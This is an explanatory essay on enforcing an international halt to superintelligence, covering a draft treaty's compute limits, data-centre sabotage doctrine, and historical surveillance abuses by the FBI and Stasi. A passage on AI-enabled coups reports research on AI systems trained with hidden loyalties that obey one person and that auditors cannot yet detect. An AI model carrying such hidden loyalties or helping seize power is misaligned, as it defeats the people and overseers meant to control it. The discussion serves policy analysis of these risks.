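Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until people know how to develop it safely. They think the halt could last decades.

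The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors could not safely wait for proof of that capability, the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal report treated unlicensed uranium mining in much the same way.

The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group anyone could keep outside a monitored site.

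| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing | A week to two years |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit training computation instead, and set the limit low to leave a margin for error. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10^23 operations.

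Governments would have 120 days to move every larger group of chips into declared sites, where inspectors would monitor their use continuously. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Factories could sell new chips only under supervision, and countries outside the treaty would normally get none. This would make membership attractive, because members could keep running their existing AI services.

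Ten hidden groups of 16 chips could finish the same two-year run in about 73 days if they worked together perfectly. The treaty therefore forbids owners to combine small groups and bans research into training methods that would make this easier. It also restricts research that makes AI or AI chips much more efficient, because the limits on compute would otherwise lose their effect. Officials would interview researchers and track their jobs. These are unusually broad restrictions on science, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them but see no alternative.

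At the start, the United States and China would be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council. Any government could ask for a surprise inspection, and if the council agreed, inspectors would have to receive access within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

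Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two countries check on each other. Each would run its own verification programme using its intelligence agencies and receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. Either government might therefore discover a violation that the council refused to investigate.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the council found against the country, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The draft says these actions may have to be drastic and pre-emptive, and one purpose of gathering chips in known places is to make them easier to disable. The draft bases such action on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. This legal basis is weak because the Charter's right of self-defence applies to an armed attack, and many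 lawyers would deny that training an AI model is one.

A finding against the United States or China would also need that country's own vote. The council would act towards smaller countries like two police officers who agree on whom to arrest. If the United States or China broke the rules, the other would have to decide alone whether to use force.

Two governments with this much control over the world's computers could abuse it. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but expect that an AI race would create more. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They suggest limiting the authority's powers to a narrow purpose, sharing control among several countries and requiring openness.

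This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would obey whoever built it. If it is far off, or if several rivals would reach it at about the same time, the treaty would create a powerful institution now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The case for the treaty as a whole also depends on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or expects AI systems to help make their successors safe, could reasonably prefer a short pause or ordinary regulation.

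The draft may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues let people keep using existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warn that if governments waited until models could do so, governments would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how companies trained it, which would be much more intrusive.

### Sabotage without a treaty

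In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states might restrain each other without an authority. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might plant an insider to corrupt a training run, hack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance through AI.

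The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. The penalty here is the loss of an AI project instead of cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this position, because large data centres are hard to protect. They want governments to make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

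This is closer to self-help than to policing, because each state gathers its own evidence, judges its rival and punishes it. Locke's objection to people judging their own cases applies especially well here, because a state losing the race has a strong motive to find its rival guilty.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or rely on sabotage to stop it. Hidden submarines made nuclear deterrence more stable, but hidden data centres would make deterrence less stable, because rivals cannot threaten a project they don't know about. Sabotage may also gain little time. If a rival is a year ahead and each attack delays it by two months, the attacker has to succeed six times to draw level, and the rival would probably respond in the meantime.

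Mistakes are another danger. An ordinary fire at a data centre could look like sabotage, and a large but harmless training run could look like an attempt at domination. If one nuclear power bombed another because of such a mistake, the attack could do more harm than the AI project.

The threat of sabotage could still help a treaty. A government that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to let inspectors confirm that nothing forbidden is happening there. And if the United States and China blocked each other on the treaty's council, sabotage might be the only way left for either to enforce the rules.

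### Where governments stand

The United States opposes an international authority. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the Security Council meeting in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

At the same meeting, China called for restrictions and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China has also founded its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 29 signatory countries at its July launch, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

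But a government can support the UN's role in AI without accepting inspectors. In late November, China voted for a Russian draft resolution that affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft supports two bodies that the General Assembly set up in 2025, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Both can study and discuss AI, but neither can compel a company to do anything. A UN committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57 after objections from the United States and the EU (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)), and the full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

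The EU wants a global pact, but not that draft. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its efforts after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. The EU is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. A Democratic Congress could pass stricter American rules if it had enough votes to overcome a veto, and those rules might make a later agreement easier. But Congress cannot negotiate a treaty, and a president who dislikes one need not sign it.

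UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments at the Barbados summit for a shared framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, reports the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Britain may be better placed to bring the great powers together, since it will soon chair the G20 and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement.

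The United States and China have started to deal with each other directly on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further dialogue between the two governments. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal on incidents narrow, and the channel does not limit what either country builds. It could be a first step towards the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, whose staged plan also begins with openness and building confidence. But the two countries could just as easily use the channel only to report incidents while they continue to compete in building AI.

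## How enforcement bodies become oppressive, and what restrains them

An authority strong enough to stop a superpower from training a forbidden AI model would have informants, inspectors and the means to shut down computers. Whoever ran it could also use those powers against journalists or political opponents. Security services have often done this, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

From 1956 to 1971 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran COINTELPRO, a counterintelligence program in which agents secretly tried to disrupt American political groups. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later obtained the files, and its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), describes how the abuses grew. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, spied on the whole population from 1950 until the government fell. The FBI's record is probably the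 more useful warning for a democracy, because the Bureau worked under a constitution, elected politicians and independent courts.

### A mandate nobody could define

In 1924 the attorney general, Harlan Fiske Stone, responded to earlier abuses by limiting the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, to investigating conduct that federal law forbade. He said people's political opinions were not its concern. The Church Committee called his standard clear and workable, but it lasted little more than a decade. In the mid-1930s President Franklin Roosevelt told the FBI to investigate "subversive activities", a term no law defined. Another attorney general, Robert Jackson, warned in 1940 that subversion had no definite standard, as murder and larceny do, and that people in office tend to call anyone who wants to replace them subversive.

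By the late 1960s the FBI had run five COINTELPRO programmes. One targeted the "New Left", which nobody at the Bureau could define except as "more or less an attitude", according to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976). Another, against Black "hate groups", covered Martin Luther King's nonviolent organisation. Agents also targeted two students for defending the use of a four-letter word, although the FBI did not think the New Left had inspired their demonstration.

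A vague mandate gives investigators no point at which to stop. When an FBI field office concluded that one of King's advisers was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to continue because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist either. The FBI also spent more than 25 years looking for Communist connections in the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation, despite a report from the first year that the group tended to steer clear of Communists.

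All this work produced little. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of "subversives", but prosecutors charged no one under the laws against planning or advocating the government's overthrow. Congress's auditors estimated that 1.3% (about 230) of the 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. An investigation can also prevent a crime without leading to a conviction, but investigators learned of any activity in advance, legal or illegal, in only about 2% of cases.

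After the scandal, Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines that allowed a full domestic security investigation only if specific facts pointed to violence and lawbreaking. The number of such investigations fell steeply. But like Stone's rules, the guidelines were an attorney general's own, and later attorneys general loosened them. Congress considered putting the FBI's limits into a statute, which would have been harder to change, but never passed one.

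An AI authority could have a more precise mandate than the FBI did. An inspector has much less room to interpret a limit on the number of operations in a training run than an order to prevent "dangerous AI". However, officials would have to revise the limit as training methods improved, which would widen their own reach.

### Secrecy and the surveillance court

The FBI approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing people of adultery, contacted employers to get people fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. When the committee asked an official whether nobody had died from the false labels because of luck or planning, he replied that "it just happened that way".

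FBI agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. They mailed him a recording with a note that he and his advisers took as a demand that he kill himself. In early 1968 FBI headquarters described him as a threat partly because he might one day abandon nonviolence.

Someone who receives an anonymous letter from a government agency but thinks a neighbour sent it has no reason to sue the government. The Church Committee contrasted such secret abuses with earlier ones that officials had committed openly, such as the imprisonment of 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Those victims could at least go to court, although the Supreme Court upheld the order removing them from their homes.

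Secrecy also protected officials from awkward questions inside the government. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Richard Nixon that opening people's mail was illegal and falsely said that it had stopped. The man who had headed the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone there, including himself, ask whether a plan was lawful.

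One remedy is to make officials persuade a judge before they act. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. In 1978 Congress created a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Its judges are ordinary federal judges, but they sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side.

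By 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved more than 33,000 applications and refused about a dozen. These figures make the court look more compliant than it is. Its presiding judge found that about a quarter of the applications in a three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially after judges questioned them. Officials may also avoid submitting weak applications because they know a judge will read them.

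A judge who hears only one side still depends on that side's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. A president can also avoid the court, as George W. Bush did from 2001 when he let the National Security Agency listen to some international calls without a warrant.

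The court's largest failure began in 2006, when it secretly let the government collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the programme to journalists in 2013, and two years later an ordinary appeals court held that the law had never allowed it. Warrants probably still make it harder for a president to bug a rival, because someone would have to sign a false statement that convinces a judge. But secret hearings work better when a lawyer argues the other side, and Congress made it easier to include one in 2015. An AI authority would need similar lawyers, because its hearings would often be closed to protect companies' designs and states' security.

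### Command by one person or party

J. Edgar Hoover headed the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972. One former attorney general told the Church Committee that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing. Another said that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped it.

Presidents also used the FBI to collect information on their critics and opponents. Roosevelt asked it to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy, and Lyndon Johnson had it check the staff of his election opponent, Barry Goldwater. Politicians who encourage political investigations cannot count on their own side being spared. The tax service began to investigate right-wing groups in 1961 after the White House and Congress showed an interest, and it later added left-wing groups, according to the Church Committee.

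Congress has since limited FBI directors to one ten-year term. The limit makes another Hoover unlikely, but the president can still dismiss a director, as Trump did in 2017.

Erich Mielke ran the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, from 1957 to 1989. One party controlled the country's courts, parliament and press, but that did not guarantee that its leaders controlled the Stasi. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) cites accounts that the party's ruling committee, the Politburo, did not control the Stasi from the mid-1950s. Mielke later joined the Politburo, however, so the Stasi and the Politburo were hardly separate.

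In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about one East German in 75. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends and colleagues. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to arrests, and some were very like the FBI's, such as spreading distorted stories with enough truth to ruin a person's reputation. Students who criticised the government could lose their chance of a university place, and their relatives could suffer too.

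The founders of London's Metropolitan Police tried to keep it from serving the government against the public. When the home secretary, Robert Peel, established the force in 1829, many people feared that it would become an army or a network of spies. Its officers wore blue to distinguish them from soldiers, who wore red. They carried truncheons instead of guns and were instructed to make preventing crime their main object. This approach later became known as "policing by consent", which means that police power rests on general public approval, so an individual cannot cancel an arrest by withdrawing consent.

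Textbooks often credit Peel with nine principles of policing, including the idea that the police are the public and the public are the police. In *The Invention of Peel's Principles* (2007), Susan Lentz and Robert Chaires found no evidence that Peel wrote the list, and argued that twentieth-century authors had created it. The best-known wording comes from the historian Charles Reith. The principles are still a reasonable statement of an ideal, but they are poor evidence of what Peel's officers did.

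The British public was slow to consent to being policed. In 1833 a man stabbed a constable to death when police broke up a political meeting, and the coroner's jury called it justifiable homicide. The same year, a parliamentary committee investigated Sergeant William Popay, who had joined a radical group in disguise and encouraged its members. The force dismissed him. Most British officers still patrol without guns, which suggests that policing by consent has had a lasting effect.

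The same force also shows how secrecy can defeat consent, since people who accepted uniformed constables had not agreed to undercover policing they didn't know about. From 1968 to 2008, one of its undercover units spied on mostly left-wing political groups. Some officers took the identities of dead children or had sexual relationships with the women they were watching. The judge leading a public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the unit would have been closed quickly if the public had known its methods.

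### Investigating the police from outside

Another restraint is to let someone outside a police force investigate it. After officers in Los Angeles beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, in 1991, Congress gave the federal Justice Department the power to investigate local forces for a pattern of unlawful conduct. Many of these investigations end in an agreement that a judge supervises.

*Policing the Police* (2020), by Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, examines how crime changed after these investigations. Homicides and total crime fell on average when the investigation did not follow a widely publicised use of deadly force. In five cities where it did, crime rose sharply, and Devi and Fryer estimated almost 900 extra homicides over two years. Their main explanation for the rise is that the police suddenly did less. In Chicago, recorded contacts between officers and civilians fell by almost 90% in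 the month after officials announced the investigation.

The effect of an investigation is hard to separate from the effect of anger over the killing that led to it. Devi and Fryer therefore examined cities that had a notorious incident but no investigation, and they did not find the same rise in crime. The sample of five cities is still small. The result also seems to conflict with the New York slowdown, when crime did not clearly rise, though officers there kept patrolling and mainly cut back on enforcement against minor offences.

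The study measured crime, so it doesn't show whether the investigations achieved their purpose of reducing abuse by officers. It does suggest that outside scrutiny is safer when it is routine than when it follows a scandal. If an AI inspectorate were first audited after a scandal, its inspectors might protect themselves by inspecting less.

Outside investigators may also depend on politicians. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to drop the Justice Department's cases against the Minneapolis and Louisville police. Both cases had followed notorious killings.

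### Powers that outlive their purpose

COINTELPRO began with the Communist Party, partly because Supreme Court decisions had made its members hard to prosecute. The FBI added four more programmes over the next twelve years. This is mission creep, in which an authority's powers come to be used for purposes they were not granted for. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide who had sought wider powers for intelligence agencies in 1970, later told the Church Committee that investigators start with a young man carrying a bomb, move on to one with a picket sign, and end with one whose bumper sticker supports the wrong candidate.

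The FBI ended its COINTELPRO programmes in April 1971 because it feared further exposure, not because any official had reviewed them and decided they had served their purpose. The month before, activists had broken into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the stolen files to newspapers. Ending the Stasi's work took even more pressure. Protesters occupied its offices in late 1989, and by then officers were already destroying files.

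An expiry date can force politicians to review a power. Congress set one for several of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001. They were due to lapse at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them. The power that officials had used to collect phone records did not lapse until March 2020.

The phone records seem to have been of little use. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which they made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The expiry date did help reformers, because it forced a vote in 2015. But they needed Snowden's leak to know what they were voting on, so an authority's renewal should depend on a public report of how it has used its powers.

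### What the Stasi left behind

Living under heavy surveillance may make people trust each other less, but simply comparing places cannot prove this, because Stasi officers may have recruited more informers where people already disliked the government. Lichter and colleagues used the way the Stasi was organised to address this problem.

East Germany was highly centralised, but each of the Stasi's district offices could choose its own methods, so the number of informers could differ between neighbouring counties just because they belonged to different districts. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of these district borders. To keep a county's own troublesome reputation from distorting the result, they used only the part of the difference that came from how intensively each district recruited in its other counties. They then followed people according to where they had lived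 before the Berlin Wall fell, using a long-running German household survey that has included East Germans since June 1990.

Active informers made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03%. The table shows the estimated effect of an extra 0.14 percentage points, which is one standard deviation across counties.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
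| Trust in strangers | Lower by 0.1 of a standard deviation |
| Cooperative behaviour towards others | Lower by 0.18 of a standard deviation |
| Individual income | Lower by €84 a month |
| Share of time unemployed | Higher by 1.4 percentage points |

A drop of 0.1 would move someone of average trust from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. That is small for one person but considerable for a whole county years after the informers stopped reporting. People from heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. Trust declined before incomes did, which fits the idea that people who distrust each other do less business together. Lichter and colleagues reported the same general pattern in the study's 2021 journal version.

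The study compares districts with more and less spying, so it cannot show what a country with no secret police would have been like. Where the Stasi recruited more informers, it may also have been harsher in other ways, and the estimates include the effects of everything it did there.

They may not apply directly to AI surveillance. In a sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83% involved informants and only 5% involved electronic surveillance. An AI system might reverse those proportions. Electronic surveillance doesn't require people to inform on their friends, so it might do less damage to trust between them. But it could still make people afraid to speak, and it could watch many more of them.

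### If every breach were caught

Today even an intrusive police force misses most minor offences, because officers are expensive and cannot be everywhere. AI could make enforcement so cheap and complete that almost every breach is found and punished. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that such perfect enforcement could crush civil disobedience and make unjust laws harder to change.

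Steven Foster, a lawyer who rejects perfect enforcement, fairly sets out a respectable case for it in *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths. Legislatures presumably want people to obey the laws they pass, and if a machine caught every offender, officials could not use it to single out their enemies. Bad laws would also become obvious. If cameras fined every driver who went one mile an hour over the limit, angry voters would soon make politicians raise it.

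That argument works best for laws that most voters break. A law that burdens a small minority would annoy few voters, however strictly the machines enforced it. For much of the twentieth century, sex between men was a crime in Britain and most of the United States, but many men broke the law without being caught. Some of them later lived openly enough to change other people's minds. If the police had caught every couple, far fewer people might have been able to argue for repeal.

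Civil disobedience is slightly different, because protesters often expect arrest. The Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 drew attention to an unjust rule partly by going to jail for breaking it. Guaranteed punishment would not have defeated them, but a system that read their messages might have, by having police waiting to stop them at the door.

The Media burglars committed a serious crime, and the FBI never caught them. With perfect enforcement in 1971, the FBI would probably have arrested them before they reached a newspaper, and COINTELPRO could have continued.

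Foster also points out that people can correct a bad law at several stages. A prosecutor may decline to bring charges, a jury may acquit, and a president or governor may grant a pardon. A machine that sends out fines automatically would skip most of those stages. Foster thinks American courts could resist some of this, because the Supreme Court has limited the warrantless use of heat sensors on homes and of phone location records. Those decisions would not help people in countries without similar protections.

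Even perfect detection does not guarantee equal treatment. Kolt notes that whoever controls the AI agents could decide which laws they enforce. A company might tell its agents to overlook offences that help its business, while a government might enforce every minor rule against its critics.

Much less of this applies to a rule about training large AI models. People rarely need the computing power it takes to train a frontier model to protest against their government, so an authority could check every large data centre without interfering with ordinary dissent. The danger would be much greater if the same authority read what people typed into chatbots.

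### Officers who cannot refuse

Rulers depend on many people to carry out their commands, and in a crisis some of those people may hesitate. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Police and soldiers were ready to stop them, but nobody opened fire. A month later Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge at a Berlin border crossing, faced a growing crowd, could not get clear orders, and opened the gate.

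Automated soldiers and police could be built to follow orders without hesitation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation that past coups needed. A head of state could insist on AI systems that obey him personally, or someone in an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that a government later buys. A few people might also have sole access to the AI systems that are best at tasks such as planning or hacking.

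The same change would also reduce the labor needed for surveillance. If the two million telephone conversations that the Stasi bugged lasted five minutes each, one person would need about 80 years of full-time work to listen to them. An AI system could transcribe and sort them in days, without human listeners who might come to doubt the work.

But refusal has done little to restrain quieter abuses. FBI agents mailed anonymous letters for years with little sign of protest, and the committee's witnesses still thought their programmes were justified. Human officers seem more likely to refuse to shoot into a crowd than to refuse to open someone's mail. Replacing them would therefore remove a safeguard that matters most in rare emergencies.

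Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors to check those systems for hidden loyalties. A system trained to obey the law could in theory refuse more reliably than the FBI's agents did. But the person who trains it may be the one planning the coup, and auditors cannot yet reliably prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

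Putting a human in charge of the AI may not be enough either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in democracies and autocracies, including British facial recognition vans and a Chinese surveillance platform. A common problem was that operators did not follow the oversight rules, so human review had little effect. A tired official who has approved an AI's last thousand suggestions will probably approve the next one. It would be safer to let AI flag suspected breaches but require a named person in a different body to approve any search or shutdown.

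### A world with nowhere to leave for

Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people, around a fifth of the population, left East Germany. The government had to build the Berlin Wall to keep the rest. Even then, East Germans could watch West German television and compare their lives with those in the West.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks comparison with richer and freer countries helps to bring down totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) argues that the Soviet Union ended partly because its later leaders lost faith in the system, and that the example of such countries helped to cause this. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rival to embarrass or defeat it. Better surveillance could protect it from rebels, and longer-lived leaders could postpone the succession struggles that often bring change.

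Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. He admits these numbers are speculative, but they show how much weight he puts on people being able to move to another country.

The investor Peter Thiel fears that someone could win control of the world by promising safety from AI and other dangers, and he identifies this figure with the Antichrist. In Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War* (1984), the Peace Authority ends war with an impenetrable force field and then keeps power by suppressing new technology.

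A body that inspected data centres would have much less power than the government Caplan fears. Countries would keep their own armies, courts and borders, and a journalist could still flee from one to another. But under a worldwide ban, a researcher who thought the ban was a mistake would have no other country to move to. The body would become more dangerous if it controlled a powerful AI of its own or could switch off other countries' computers without their consent.

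### The danger of having no authority

Leaving AI companies alone could also concentrate power. The leading companies have recently been within a few months of each other, but Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes how that gap could become an enormous difference in ability if AI began to improve AI much faster. Only the leading company's own systems could then protect anyone from what it had built.

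Police and soldiers would then depend on that company. If its AI secretly obeyed the chief executive, the government would be relying on systems that he or she could turn against it. A company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. A state that won the race to build advanced AI could do the same, and it would already have an army.

This is a good reply to people who see an authority as the only route to tyranny, but its strength depends on how suddenly AI improves. If several companies stayed roughly level, each could limit what the others did. Planned Obsolescence points out that a close race would also leave companies less time to make their systems safe. The measures the blog favours would need a third party to verify that companies comply.

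An authority could also increase the danger by favouring one company. If its rules were very expensive to meet, smaller rivals might give up, and its officials might come to depend on the one company that remained. The authority would be less dangerous if it kept several developers in business and had no power to run their models itself.

### Safeguards that governments have tried

Supporters of an AI authority propose keeping its scope narrow, separating the people who inspect from those who decide, giving it an expiry date, and letting courts review what it does. Each of these safeguards has been tried in other fields.

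| Safeguard | Where governments have used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Stone's limit on the Bureau in 1924 | It lasted little more than a decade |
| Separate inspectors and deciders | International nuclear inspection | Inspectors could report breaches but not punish them; the deciders often disagreed |
| Expiry date | American surveillance powers after 2001 | Congress renewed them for years, though the deadline helped reformers in 2015 |
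| Review by judges | The American surveillance court | Judges changed many requests but also secretly approved mass collection |
| Outside investigation | American police forces since 1994 | Mixed effects on crime; the investigations depend on the government of the day |

Separating the people who inspect from the people who decide on punishment has probably worked best against abuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish a country over a false accusation, because any punishment requires governments to act. This separation did not prevent every misuse. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Many of the inspectors were on loan from their governments. When the Security Council replaced the inspection body later that year, it made the new inspectors UN employees.

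Dividing the work can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented AI systems, like centralised ones, can support authoritarian practices, because responsibility is spread among many people. An AI inspectorate might blame the government for ordering a search, while the government blamed the inspectorate's advice. The law would need to name one official responsible for each decision.

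Court review can come too late for a suspension as short as the one in June 2026, so an emergency order should lapse within days unless a judge extends it. Police in many countries must likewise release suspects or bring them before a judge within a short time. This safeguard is well tested against national police, but no international court can make a great power obey.

The newer technical safeguards have a much shorter track record. Engineers have proposed chips that could be disabled only if several governments agreed, so that no government could shut down a rival's data centres on its own. Others hope to train AI inspectors to refuse unlawful orders. Governments have not yet relied on either safeguard in a serious dispute, when one of them would have a strong reason to look for a way around it.

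## Enforcement without a central authority

People who fear a powerful authority often want to divide its work among many participants, such as rival companies, insurers and private auditors. The best evidence that this can succeed comes from Elinor Ostrom's research on shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities whose members had preserved such resources for centuries by watching and punishing each other. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless a government controlled it or somebody owned it.

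### Villagers who watch each other

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count a man's cows. A local official fined anyone who sent too many, and kept half the fine.

On some Spanish canals, farmers take water in turn. The next farmer is already there waiting for the water, and he has the most reason to object if the farmer before him keeps his gate open too long, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Penalties usually start small, since a first offender may have made a mistake or had a bad year, and rise if he does it again.

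Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to share. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that most of the evidence supported her findings. AI developers meet only some of the conditions.

| Condition | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who belongs | Partly; few companies train frontier models, but anyone can alter a published one |
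| Rules suit local conditions | Partly; developers know their models best, but rules go out of date quickly |
| Those affected help make the rules | Developers do, but the public, which bears most of the risk, has little say |
| Monitoring is cheap, and monitors answer to the members | No; rivals cannot see each other's tests |
| Penalties start small and rise | No; developers have no agreed penalties, and a first breach could be catastrophic |
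| Members can settle disputes cheaply | No; they would have to sue or argue in public |
| The government lets members organise | Mostly, though competition law limits what rivals may agree |
| Large systems have several layers | Barely; national testing institutes share some findings |

Monitoring is the most serious gap, although inspectors or better measuring devices could narrow it. It is harder to change who suffers. Herders who overgraze a pasture ruin it for themselves, but most victims of a dangerous model would be people outside the industry.

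Ostrom's communities also had some help from the state. For example, Spanish law recognises the decisions of Valencia's irrigation court. This kind of mutual monitoring could cover AI companies and perhaps a small group of states, but it would not find an anonymous criminal.

### Safety without police officers

Police abolitionists think communities can replace the police. In *A World Without Police* (2021), the political theorist Geo Maher argues that American policing grew out of slave patrols and strike-breaking and still protects property more than people. He also points out that American courts have held that the police generally have no legal duty to protect any particular person. He would rely on neighbourhood safety groups, after-school programmes and restorative justice, in which offenders meet the people they harmed and try to repair the damage. He thinks replacing the police would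 also require ending capitalism.

Maher quotes the criminologist David Bayley's claim that the police do not prevent crime. Bayley made it in the 1990s, before most of the better studies of hot-spot policing and police force size, which contradict it. The case for community groups is stronger and doesn't depend on Bayley's claim.

Patrick Sharkey, Gerard Torrats-Espinosa and Delaram Takyar tested whether community nonprofits reduce crime in *Community and the Crime Decline* (2017). They followed 264 American cities for more than twenty years and counted nonprofits that worked on crime, neighbourhood development and young people. Simply comparing cities with more and fewer of these groups would be misleading, because people often start them where crime is getting worse. So they used the growth of nonprofits in unrelated fields, such as the arts and medical research, to isolate the growth in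 community groups that came from more available funding rather than from rising crime.

They estimated that ten more community organisations per 100,000 residents reduced the murder rate by 9%, violent crime by 6% and property crime by 4%. In a city of 100,000 people with ten murders a year, that is about one fewer murder a year, similar to the estimated effect of 10 to 17 extra police officers. The method fails if whatever brought money to the arts also reduced crime in some other way, such as by creating jobs.

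These cities kept their police throughout. Even if the estimates are right, the study supports paying for community groups as well as officers, but it cannot show what would happen if the groups worked without police.

Something similar may help with misuse of AI. From late 2017 the UK's National Crime Agency bought online advertisements warning young people that paying for attacks on websites was illegal. Ben Collier and colleagues found in 2019 that such attacks stopped growing in Britain during the campaign but kept growing in the United States. But a police agency ran the campaign and used the threat of prosecution. After-school programmes have no obvious equivalent for a company deciding whether to skip a safety test.

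### The nuclear operators' institute

Companies may police each other if they expect to suffer for one another's mistakes. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made other American nuclear operators realise that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

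Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute worked. It sent teams that included staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. At a closed annual meeting, chief executives learned how every plant had scored, so an executive whose plant had done badly had to face his peers. The industry's own insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

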